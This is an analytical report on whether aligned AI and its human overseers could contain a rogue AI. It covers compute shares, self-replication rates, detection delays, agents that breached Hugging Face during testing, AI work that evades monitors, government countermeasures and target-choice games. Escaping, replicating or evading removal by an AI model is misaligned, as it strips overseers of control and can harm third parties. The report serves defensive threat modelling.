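The world total is uncertain. Epoch AI says that most of its intervals for chip sales run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. If the total is off by that much, OpenAI's share could be as low as 7% or as high as 16%, rather than 11%. Chips also take time to go into service. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly 15% of them.

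These errors are small compared with the difference in compute between an escaped AI and a misaligned fleet. A 99 to 1 split is already a pessimistic estimate for an AI that has to steal or rent its compute, while 90 to 10 is close to the central estimate if a leading developer's model turns against the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In an example from Epoch AI, they begin with 20% of the world's compute between them, and their combined share grows by about a third each year. It doubles to 40% in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the two companies had equal shares at that point, a misaligned model at either one would start with 40% of the world's compute, and an aligned side that held all the rest would have an advantage of only 1.5 to 1.

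## Whether a foothold grows faster than it can be contained

An AI that escaped from its developer would probably start with well under 1% of the world's compute, so it would have to grow to reach a 99 to 1 or 90 to 10 split. Its growth would depend on how fast it gained hardware and how fast defenders took it away. Epidemiologists make a similar comparison between a disease's new infections and recoveries.

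### Growth and removal

Let F be the amount of compute in the foothold. Suppose the rogue AI adds to it at a rate g and defenders remove parts of it at a rate k, both measured as a fraction of its current size. Then

dF/dt = (g − k)F

Suppose each unit of compute in the foothold brings in new compute at rate g, and defenders find and remove each unit at an average rate k. Each unit then brings in g/k units of new compute, on average, before defenders find it. This ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease, so the foothold grows if it is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

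A foothold can grow while its share of total compute falls, because companies keep installing chips. If aligned compute grows at a rate m, the ratio of rogue to aligned compute changes at a rate of g − k − m, so the rogue share rises only if g − k is greater than m.

Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1,000 of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents and doubles its compute every month, while everyone else's grows 2.6-fold a year. If nobody removes any of its hardware, it reaches 1% of the world's compute after about eight months and 10% after about 12. If the world total were 40 million at the start, roughly the number expected to be running by late 2026, the AI would need only about six more weeks to reach 10%.

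If defenders remove half of the foothold each month, the AI's doubling only replaces what it loses, and its share falls from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 42,000 after a year. The table also shows two weaker removal efforts.

| Part of the foothold that defenders remove each month | Growth of the foothold per month | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 8 months | 12 months |
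| 25% | 1.5 times | 16 months | 23 months |
| 40% | 1.2 times | 4 years | 6 years |
| 50% | None | Never | Never |

Near the break-even point, a small increase in the removal rate makes a large difference. At a removal rate of 40% a month, the AI holds a tenth of the world's compute after six years. At 46%, its share stops rising, although the amount of compute it holds still grows slowly.

An AI that began with 1% and lost nothing would reach 10% in about four months instead of 12. Removing half of the foothold each month would still stop it, so in this simple model the starting share doesn't affect whether removal works.

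### Running out of easy targets

The AI in the example could not keep doubling its compute every month forever. In the last month before it reached 10%, it would have to add about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. It would have started with the computers that were easiest to get, and those would run out.

Biologists represent this by adding a ceiling, C, the most that a population can reach with the resources available to it:

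dF/dt = gF(1 − F/C) − kF

Growth slows as F approaches C, and the foothold settles at C(1 − k/g). Suppose the AI can run only on hacked computers, and C is 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's compute. This is the generous upper estimate for a botnet given earlier. If the foothold would double monthly without a ceiling and defenders remove a quarter of it each month, it settles at about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the world's compute. It would never reach 1% unless the AI found another source of hardware, such as a government willing to host it.

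Defenders can also repair vulnerable computers before the AI reaches them. They don't have to repair them all to eliminate the foothold, just as vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. If they repair half, and the AI wastes half its attempts on repaired computers, the foothold settles at about 6,800 computers instead of 47,000. If they repair 59%, it dies out, even though they still remove only a quarter of it each month.

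Computer worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, can grow fast and then slow abruptly when they run out of computers to infect. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of computers infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers. Defenders had no time to respond, but after reaching about 75,000 machines, the worm had almost no others left to infect.

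A large AI model couldn't spread as quickly as the Slammer worm. Slammer was less than 500 bytes long, while Kimi K2.6 is 500 gigabytes, about a billion times larger, and would take over an hour to send at a gigabit a second. Few of the computers that received the model could run it. An AI might compensate by finding new flaws after the first one stopped working, which Slammer couldn't do. Each new flaw would let the AI infect more computers, so its growth might come in bursts.

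### How well AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills that g depends on. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of self-replication tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The figures come from 11 of the 20 tests in the RepliBench collection. These tests cover getting a model's parameters, getting compute, installing a copy and keeping it running. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and compute. They struggled to install copies and keep them running, which are the steps a foothold depends on most.

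UK AISI ran the tests in an isolated environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment companies where possible. A model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate by itself, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it could, because in a real attempt it would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to manage this, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without instructions.

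An AI that succeeds at 60% of the separate tasks involved in replication can have a much lower success rate for the whole sequence. If replication took four steps and the AI had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. If each copy tried once a month, the number of copies would grow by 13% a month, and defenders would have to remove about 12% of them each month to keep the number level. If the chance at each step rose to 90%, the AI would complete all four 66% of the time, and defenders would have to remove about 40% of the copies each month.

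So moderate progress on each step could make containment more than three times as demanding. Models have improved considerably since summer 2025, so AISI's published scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. A real AI could also try more than once a month, though each failed attempt might expose it.

### How quickly defenders notice

A foothold can't be removed until someone detects it. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, cites computer security figures in which the delay before organisations detected an intrusion fell over a decade from about 205 days to about 11. A foothold that doubled every month would grow more than a hundredfold in 205 days but by only 28% in 11. The share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves stayed near 43% over the same decade.

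In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. If each needed as much memory as a copy of Kimi K2.6 working on a long project, all 1,200 would fit on roughly 200 H100 GPUs, or about 0.001% of the world's compute.

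According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In that time, a foothold that doubled monthly would grow by less than a quarter, while one that doubled daily would grow 512-fold.

The incident provides little evidence about g, because the agents ran on hardware that OpenAI already controlled. For the same reason, it probably makes removal look easier than it would be. OpenAI could stop the agents once it had identified them, but removing copies from other people's computers would require each of the many owners to act.

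The Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, shows how slow such owners can be. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had cut the worm off from its creators. Even if ten million machines had been infected when the clean-up began, the owners would have removed only about 3% of the infections a month. Owners of expensive AI servers would have more reason to act than people with an old home computer, but the 50% a month in the earlier example would still be much faster than the Conficker clean-up.

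Some botnets disappear much faster because they depend on a few central computers, which police can seize. An AI might have no such centre if each copy could run and plan by itself.

The copies that defenders find first may be the least important ones. Suppose a foothold has 500 careless copies, which halve in number every month as defenders find them, and 500 careful ones, which grow by 10% a month. The total falls from 1,000 to about 730 in three months, so the defenders seem to be winning. By the eighth month it has passed 1,000 again, and nearly all the copies are careful ones. A model with a constant removal rate misses this, because in it a copy that has survived for a year is as likely to be found as a new one.

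### When removal has a fixed capacity

In the equations so far, defenders remove the same fraction of the foothold however large it becomes. But they might only be able to clear a fixed amount each month, since each case takes investigators' time and perhaps a court order. Suppose the aligned side assigns a million H100-equivalents to the search and clears 10,000 rogue ones a month. A foothold that doubles monthly would outgrow this effort once it passed about 14,400 H100-equivalents.

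If such a foothold began with 1,000 H100-equivalents and the search started after three months, it would have 8,000, and the defenders would clear it in about five weeks. If the search started after four months, it would have 16,000 and would keep growing. The one-month delay would decide the outcome unless the defenders could increase their capacity. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn more generally that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

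Under these assumptions, the compute ratio matters again. The aligned side needs about 69 H100-equivalents of search compute for each rogue H100-equivalent. This ratio is g divided by the amount that each searching unit clears per month. A 99 to 1 majority can contain the foothold if it assigns at least 70% of its compute to the search, but a 9 to 1 majority would fail even if it assigned all of its compute. If each searching unit were ten times as effective, the required ratio would fall to about 7 to 1, and both majorities could succeed.

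Nobody knows how effective such a search would be. It might not depend much on compute, since having more chips doesn't make a court order faster to obtain.

### What governments might do

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which people played senior American officials facing a rogue AI. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times with different groups, in two-hour sessions of two turns each. In the first turn, the players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

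The players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If a country suspected China, it might threaten retaliation even though it needed Chinese help to search Chinese computers. In the model, k could stay near zero until investigators identified the attacker.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted an advance plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, but believed the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Smith and colleagues add that the government would have limited ability to monitor the AI and would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

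The exercise is useful evidence about what officials would find difficult. It can't show that an AI would spread so widely, because the designers wrote that into the scenario. They also gave the players no large aligned AI workforce to help with the search.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three measures that the United States could take quickly and alone against an AI that had already spread worldwide: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the Internet and specialised AI tools. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

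The explosions would damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. By Vermeer's rough estimate, it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. The pulses would also destroy aligned hardware along with rogue hardware. If each side lost the same fraction, a 99 to 1 ratio would not change, and many people would lose electricity.

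Shutting down the Internet would mainly reduce g, by making it harder for the AI to reach new computers. Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut it down completely, because it has more than a thousand exchange points and many private connections. He adds that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and that people would then have to coordinate the removal without the Internet. A shutdown could therefore reduce k too, and it would help only if g fell by more.

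He describes two speculative kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would spread to computers and use up their capacity so that the rogue AI couldn't use it, in effect lowering the ceiling C. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies, raising k. Either might get out of control, and restrictions that kept the hunter safe might also make it too weak to win.

Compute could make up for that weakness. A rogue AI would have to find hardware on scattered devices, while the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be enough to overcome the restrictions, provided that an AI's ability depends on how much compute it has. If restrictions made each hunter a tenth as effective, for example, ten times as many would restore the same total effort, as long as they didn't keep searching the same places.

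Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, though he considers them likely to be critical to any response. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to a foothold that has already spread around the world. Local measures might be enough against a smaller one. He recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis so they can act quickly.

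### Misbehaviour that passes from one AI to the next

Removal can't eliminate the foothold if new rogue systems keep appearing. If developers accidentally create rogue AI at a steady rate s, and the removal rate k exceeds the growth rate g, the foothold shrinks only until it reaches s/(k − g). For example, if s is 1,000 H100-equivalents a month and k exceeds g by 10 percentage points a month, the foothold settles at 10,000 H100-equivalents.

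EleutherAI built a more detailed model of this problem in 2026. It divides the work of AI systems that help build later AI systems into two pools. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes them harder to oversee. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind. The division is by task, so if a system misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its work belongs to the uncooperative pool.

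Cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative successors by mistake. EleutherAI calls this leakage and estimates it at about 6% of the cooperative pool's output. Nothing leaks the other way, because neglect is unlikely to make a system more cooperative. Apart from leakage, the two pools reproduce equally well in the central estimate, partly because of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

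Developers and cooperative AIs build monitors and fix the misbehaviour they find, while uncooperative AIs work on avoiding detection. The uncooperative share starts at 5%. Monitoring covers half of the misbehaviour, and fixes block about 28% of it. Under the central assumptions, the uncooperative share then rises to about 25% and levels off.

The uncooperative share stops at 25% because new work then has the same mix as the existing pools. The cooperative pool of 75 units produces about 4.7 units of uncooperative work, and the uncooperative pool of 25 units produces another 25. Evasion has weakened the monitors, so fixes block only about 19% of this uncooperative work, leaving 24 units. Blocking also destroys some work, which reduces total output from 100 units to 96. The uncooperative share of new work is therefore 24/96, or 25%.

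The cooperative side starts with 95% of the work, a better position than 9 to 1, but it would end up with the same share even if it started with 99%. However, the uncooperative work may come from many systems that misbehave occasionally and have no common plan, so an uncooperative share of 25% isn't equivalent to a 75 to 25 split in a war.

In the central case, the uncooperative share grows gradually. It passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, and takes more than five years to pass 20%. EleutherAI also ran the model with many other plausible values. In 35% of those runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long term. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the fastest quarter passed 20% within about five months of AI matching people's contribution.

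Any one of several changes would keep the central case below 10%:

| Change from the central estimate | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage | About half |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces less effectively | About 30% less |
| More effort on monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster repair of known misbehaviour | About 6 times |

Faster repair can only help so much, because developers can't fix what they haven't noticed. Even with extremely fast repair, the uncooperative share would stay at about 8%.

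EleutherAI acknowledges serious weaknesses in the model. It assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can pass itself on to later systems, though little of it can. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5%. The model also holds the rates of leakage, reproduction and repair constant, and EleutherAI estimated several important values from weak evidence or none. The model becomes unreliable when the uncooperative pool is large, because it leaves out direct attacks on the cooperative pool and any extra effort that developers make once they see the danger. The prediction that uncooperative work levels off at 25% is therefore less credible than the prediction that it can grow from 5%.

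Some of the omissions make the model too optimistic. An uncooperative AI might find a new way to spread that works for a few months before anyone blocks it. When EleutherAI let the rates of leakage and reproduction vary over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the changes.

The model also suggests that observed misbehaviour might give developers some warning. The chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much as people do, and falls to 29% if it is higher. But a good record is never conclusive, because for every safe run EleutherAI found a dangerous one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's.

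## Whether any fixed ratio predicts victory

Models of growth and removal depend on values that nobody has measured for AI. Military planners have a similar problem before every war, and they often use fixed ratios instead. One rule is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Another is that a government fighting guerrillas needs ten soldiers for each guerrilla. A third is that it needs 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, regardless of the enemy's size. An aligned side with a 9 to 1 advantage in compute would easily meet the first rule and narrowly miss the second, while one with 99 to 1 would meet both, but these rules don't reliably predict who wins.

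### Three to one

According to *COIN Manpower Ratios* (Thiel, 2011), the US Army teaches its second lieutenants to plan on needing three times the enemy's numbers for a successful attack. The Dupuy Institute, an American research group that collects data on past battles, thinks the rule grew out of the American Civil War.

The 3 to 1 rule has more than one version. According to a US Army manual, defenders have a better than even chance against an attacker about three times as strong. A 1992 RAND version, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, is about losses instead of victory. In that version, both sides lose the same fraction of their troops at 3 to 1 if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. If 3,000 soldiers attack 1,000 and each side loses a tenth, the attackers lose 300 and the defenders 100. On average, each defender has then caused nine times as many losses as each attacker.

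In a 1958 Army manual, losses are inversely proportional to combat power, so an advancing force with a 5 to 1 advantage would lose about a fifth as many troops as its enemy. With a 3 to 1 advantage it would lose a third as many troops as its enemy, but under RAND's version it would lose three times as many. The two rules may be consistent, since "combat power" can already include the benefit of good positions, but a planner who knew only the headcount couldn't tell which to use.

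The Dupuy Institute compared the Army's published rule with 243 battles and found evidence against it. A stricter selection of cases provided stronger evidence against it. In that selection, attackers won all 17 battles in which they had between about 8 and 18 times the defender's strength, and both battles in which they had between 56 and 110 times.

The two test cases in this report, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, fall within those ranges. The record is encouraging for the larger side, but it doesn't prove that victory is nearly certain. An attacker with an 84% chance of winning each battle would win 17 in a row about one time in 20, and two wins out of two are consistent with almost any odds. The attackers in these battles also knew where the enemy was, and an aligned side might not know where a rogue AI is.

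### A battle or a whole front

The most famous argument about the 3 to 1 rule concerned a hypothetical war between NATO and the Soviet bloc in Central Europe. In 1982, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union and its allies couldn't win such a war quickly. Wikipedia's *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* lists his reasons, which included slow Soviet mobilisation and the difficulty of attacking through towns. He also relied on the 3 to 1 rule, when the overall balance was about 2 to 1 against NATO.

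An attacker with an overall advantage of 2 to 1 can have much better odds in one place. Suppose ten divisions defend ten equal sectors of a front against 20 attacking divisions. The attacker can put one division in each of nine sectors and 11 in the tenth, where it has an advantage of 11 to 1. If three defending divisions from neighbouring sectors arrive in time, the advantage falls to 2.75 to 1. So even if the rule held in every battle, a planner couldn't use it to predict who would win the war without knowing how fast each side could move and how many divisions would fit in a sector.

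Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, criticised Mearsheimer's reliance on the rule in the journal *International Security* in 1988. His alternative, the Adaptive Dynamic Model, simulates a war day by day. The defender gives up ground to save troops when its losses become too heavy, and the attacker can slow down to reduce its losses. The same starting ratio can therefore lead to different results. A rogue AI that abandoned one data centre to protect its copies elsewhere would be making a similar trade.

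The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts that Epstein then cited Trevor Dupuy's historical research against the rule, and that Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data and conclusions. Dupuy defended his work in the summer of 1989, after which the editors ended the exchange. By then, Samuel Huntington, Eliot Cohen and Barry Posen had joined the wider debate about Europe's defences.

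The dispute left the central question open because no war in Europe tested either man's forecast. In *Mearsheimer's Folly*, White (2017) later judged some of Mearsheimer's bold claims about NATO's strength "clearly wrong". For AI, Epstein's objection seems the more useful part of the debate, because a 9 to 1 ratio describes the first day of a conflict, and both sides will respond to what happens that day.

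### How forces fight

Another participant, Stephen Biddle, later argued that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, matters most. His book *Military Power* (2004) describes methods that armies developed during the First World War to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve.

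Biddle's cases include the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through British trenches without a large overall advantage in numbers. In Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but failed to break through a deep defence. He also found that the usual measures of national strength predicted the winners of modern wars little better than a coin toss.

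According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle thinks that most international relations theorists ignore force employment, and that modellers leave it out or hold it constant because they believe nobody can measure it. Nobody has found good empirical support for the 3 to 1 rule, but Biddle admits that predictions based on force employment also have a "poor" record. Force employment may explain past battles better than it predicts new ones, because an analyst can't be sure how well an army will fight until it fights.

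Biddle's findings are compatible with the Dupuy Institute's 17 victories. Skill may decide fights between forces of roughly similar size but matter less than numbers when one side is many times larger. If so, how an aligned side used its compute would matter much more at 3 to 1 than at 99 to 1.

### Ten soldiers for each guerrilla

Searching for hidden AI is more like fighting insurgents than fighting a tank battle, and counterinsurgency has its own rules of thumb. The older rule, which Thiel tries to debunk, is that a government needs ten times the insurgents' strength.

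Some evidence supports it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) gives results for wars against insurgents with broad popular support:

| Government's advantage in numbers | How often the government won |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 or less | Never |
| 6 to 1 to 10 to 1 | Half the time |
| 10 to 1 or more | Three quarters of the time |

A 9 to 1 advantage falls in the middle row, where the government's chances are even. The last row has no upper limit, so the table doesn't show how much better 99 to 1 would be than 10 to 1. A rogue AI's equivalent of popular support might be owners or governments willing to give it hardware, which would make it harder to remove.

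But experienced soldiers have rejected the rule. Richard Clutterbuck, writing in 1966 about the war in Malaya, called the idea that each guerrilla ties down 10 to 12 government troops a "dangerous illusion". He thought the number of troops a government needs depends little on the number of guerrillas.

### Twenty soldiers per thousand inhabitants

*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) took up Clutterbuck's point that most government troops in such a war guard villages, control movement and cut off supplies rather than chase guerrillas through the jungle. Their number should therefore depend on how many people they have to protect. Quinlivan compared the combined size of the army and police in several operations.

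| Operation | Security forces | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia | About 20,000 | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 115,000 | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | Over 111,000 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland | About 32,000 | About 20 |

For comparison, the United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. The American force that policed part of occupied Germany after 1945 had a similar ratio, with one constable for every 450 civilians, or about 2.2 per 1,000.

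Quinlivan chose these cases to illustrate his argument, and the forces didn't always achieve anything he would call victory. He considered enough troops necessary for success but not sufficient. He also showed that keeping ten soldiers per 1,000 people in a city of a million could require a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and that within two years every infantry soldier would have served there. AI systems don't need rest or time with their families, so an aligned side could keep much more of its force at work.

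The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual adopted Quinlivan's approach. In a passage that the Army reprints on its website, the manual warned that no fixed ratio of troops to enemy fighters ensures success. It recommended counting troops per inhabitant and gave 20 per 1,000 as a common minimum. Later guidance left out that figure, and according to Small Wars Journal, the revised manuals of 2013 and 2014 contain no benchmarks for force size.

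### Looking for a threshold

Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) is one of the largest tests of the idea. He collected data on 171 campaigns since the First World War and tested statistically whether several measures of force size were related to success. He found that troops per inhabitant was related to success, but he found no threshold above which success became likely and no special support for the figure of 20 per 1,000.

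A relationship without a threshold is of limited use to a planner because it doesn't show how many troops are enough. Suppose a government's chance of success rises steadily from 40% with five soldiers per 1,000 people to 60% with 45. Each extra soldier per 1,000 adds half a percentage point, so going from 19 to 21 adds only one point.

Other researchers disagree even about whether the number of troops per inhabitant predicts the outcome of a counterinsurgency. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven large studies. Goode, Friedman, and Kneece and colleagues found that it did. Hossack, Blaho and Kaiser, and the institute's Christopher Lawrence found no such link.

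The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Kneece's team used the population of the area where troops were operating, while most of the others used the whole country's. If 100,000 soldiers fight in provinces with four million people, in a country of 20 million, the first method gives a density of 25 soldiers per 1,000 people and the second gives five. Kneece's team also counted a government as successful if it avoided military defeat, even when the war was indecisive.

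Governments also tend to send more troops to wars that are going badly, so large forces appear in the data alongside many defeats. This could hide a real benefit from extra troops, so a study that finds no relationship between troop numbers and victory is only weak evidence that they don't matter.

### Guarding and hunting

Troops per inhabitant and troops per insurgent can give opposite impressions of the same war. Malaya had 111,000 soldiers and police, or 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. They would have had a 55 to 1 advantage against 2,000 guerrillas, but only 11 to 1 against 10,000. If half of the guerrillas surrendered, the government's numerical advantage would double, but it would still have the same number of villages to guard.

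An aligned side would have to guard hospitals, banks and laboratories whether the rogue side was large or small, and it would also have to find and shut down the rogue side's compute. Suppose guarding takes 2% of the compute outside the rogue side's control, the same proportion as 20 per 1,000, and hunting takes ten times the rogue side's compute. The table gives every amount as a share of the world's compute.

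| Rogue side's share | For guarding | For hunting | Total needed | Aligned side has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 100% | 102% | 90% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 12% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 99.99% |

Neither ratio has strong support even for human wars, so the totals aren't estimates, but the table does show that guarding takes more compute than hunting when the rogue side's share is below about 0.2%. An escaped AI on stolen or rented hardware would probably start below that level. Its opponents should therefore work out how much compute they need from the amount they have to protect, which they can count, rather than from the size of a hidden enemy. If a leading developer's whole fleet turned hostile, almost all of the work would be hunting, and a ratio based on the enemy's size would be more useful.

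A ratio of forces to the area or population they protect must be adapted for software, because a soldier can guard only one village at a time, while a repair to a program protects every computer that installs it. A million identical computers may need only one repair, but 10,000 different programs may need 10,000. The number of different systems in use might therefore replace population in the ratio. The aligned side could reduce that number by making systems more alike, at the risk that one flaw would expose them all.

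The ratio needed also depends on the kind of operation. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that protecting a population takes more troops per inhabitant than concentrating on the enemy, and that forces sent abroad need a higher density than those fighting at home. The analysis on the U.S. Army website adds that a government needs fewer troops in total when more of them are local. For AI, this might favour defences that each owner runs on its own machines over help from another company's AI, which would have less information about normal activity there.

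If the rogue AI held a guarded data centre, or a government defended one for it, the aligned side would be attacking a prepared position rather than policing, and the 3 to 1 rule would be the closest comparison. With 90% of the compute, the aligned side would reach 3 to 1 by using a third of its share. With 99%, it would need only about 3% of its share. But having more compute wouldn't get anyone into a guarded building, so the forces that mattered might be human ones.

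### The wars that nobody started

The cases behind these ratios, like the battles used to test Lanchester's laws, are all conflicts that somebody chose to fight. The Dupuy Institute points out that attackers will attack with less than a 3 to 1 advantage if they expect surprise or trust that their troops are better. The German army often did so in the Second World War, as did Israel in its wars with its Arab neighbours. As White describes it, Mearsheimer's own analysis assumed that states start wars only when they feel assured of success.

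Suppose 100 armies each consider attacking an enemy of equal size. Twenty have a plan to surprise the enemy that gives them a 70% chance of winning, and the other 80 have a 20% chance. If only the first 20 attack, historians will find that attackers without superior numbers win 70% of the time. If all 100 attacked, they would win 30% of the time.

The record of weak sides that fought is therefore a better guide to how a rogue AI would fare if it waited for a good opportunity than to how weak sides would fare in general. An AI that attacks by mistake, or is discovered by its developer before it is ready, is more like the average of all 100 armies.

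## How the number of targets changes the share needed

A rogue AI that can choose when to attack can usually also choose where. The defenders have to spread their compute over everything it might attack, while it can concentrate its own on one target. How much this helps the AI depends on how many targets there are and whether the defenders can lose any of them and still win.

### The Colonel Blotto game

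In 1921, the mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game now called Colonel Blotto. Two sides each divide a fixed force among n targets without seeing the other's choice. The side that sends more force to a target takes it, and each side tries to take as many as it can. Researchers have since applied the game to cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026).

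Suppose there are three targets, the aligned side has 12 units of force and the rogue side has 5. If the aligned side puts 4 units on each target, the rogue side can take any one of them by sending all 5 units there. Any other division leaves some target with fewer than 4 units, so a rogue side that knows the division can always take a target. But if the rogue side always sends its 5 units to the first target, the aligned side can put 6 there and lose nothing. Both sides therefore do best to divide their forces at random. If ties go to the defender, the aligned side needs 15 units, 5 for each target, to hold them all even when the rogue side knows its plan.

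The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in 2006. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, restate his main result for n equally valuable targets, where n is at least three. If the weaker side has more than 2/n of the stronger side's force, it can expect to take a fraction of the targets equal to half the ratio of its force to the stronger side's.

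If the aligned side has 90 units of compute and the rogue side has 10, the rogue side has 1/9 as much and takes 1/18 of the targets, or 5 or 6 out of 100. The aligned side puts a random amount on each target, between 0 and 1.8 units, with an average of 0.9. The rogue side ignores about 89 targets and puts random amounts from the same range on the other 11. Each side is equally likely to have the larger force at any target the rogue side attacks, so the rogue side takes about half of those 11.

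The rogue side can't improve on this. Against the aligned side's random division, a rogue force of x units takes a target with probability x/1.8, if x is at most 1.8. Up to that limit, each unit adds about 0.56 to the expected number of targets taken, wherever the rogue side sends it, so ten units take 5.6 targets on average. Similar reasoning shows that the aligned side can't improve on its own strategy.

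A rogue side with less than 2/n of its opponent's force does worse than this rule predicts. Let r be the rogue side's force divided by its opponent's. For r between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, *Errata* (Roberson 2010) gives the rogue side's expected share of the targets as 2/n − 2/(n²r). An opponent with at least n times as much force can match the rogue side's whole force at every target, so it loses none of them. The table shows how many targets the rogue side can expect to take.

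| Number of targets | Rogue side takes at 90 to 10 | Rogue side takes at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 556 | 51 |

When the aim is to hold as many targets as possible, the aligned side keeps a larger share of the targets than its share of the force. With 90% of the force, it keeps about 94 of 100 targets. It loses this advantage if luck matters more. Kovenock and Roberson describe a version by Friedman (1958) in which each side's chance of taking a target equals its share of the force there, as in Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 1. A rogue side with 10% of the force then takes 10% of the targets, however many there are.

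Roberson's solution assumes that each side can divide its force as finely as it likes, which is reasonable for a side with millions of AI copies but not for one with ten. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solves many of the cases in which forces come in whole units.

A bigger problem is that the aligned side may not want to send its whole force. In *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008), each side keeps the value of any force it doesn't use. Suppose each of 100 targets is worth as much as one unit of compute. The rogue side still sends all ten of its units, but the aligned side, like the stronger side in the paradox of power, holds back. It sends only about 22 of its 90 units and loses about 22 targets instead of 5 or 6. It would send all 90 only if each target were worth at least 16 units.

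### When one loss is enough

An aligned side that wants to prevent any catastrophe is in a weakest-link contest, where the defender loses if the attacker takes even one target. It would lose even if it held 995 of 1,000 targets, which would be an excellent result in the Blotto game.

Small risks add up across many targets just as they do across many attacks. If the rogue side attacks all 1,000 targets, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%. Defenders might reach 99.9% with three layers of defence that each stop 90% of attacks. A fourth layer would raise each target's chance of holding to 99.99%, and the chance that all of them hold to about 90%. This requires the fourth layer to fail independently of the other three, which it probably wouldn't if copies of the same AI model ran all four.

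The rogue side might do better to attack one target with its whole force. If the defenders can't tell which target it will choose and can't move their forces once it attacks, they have to match its whole force at every target. To protect n targets, they need n times its force, which is n/(n + 1) of the total. That is 90% of the total for nine targets and 99% for 99.

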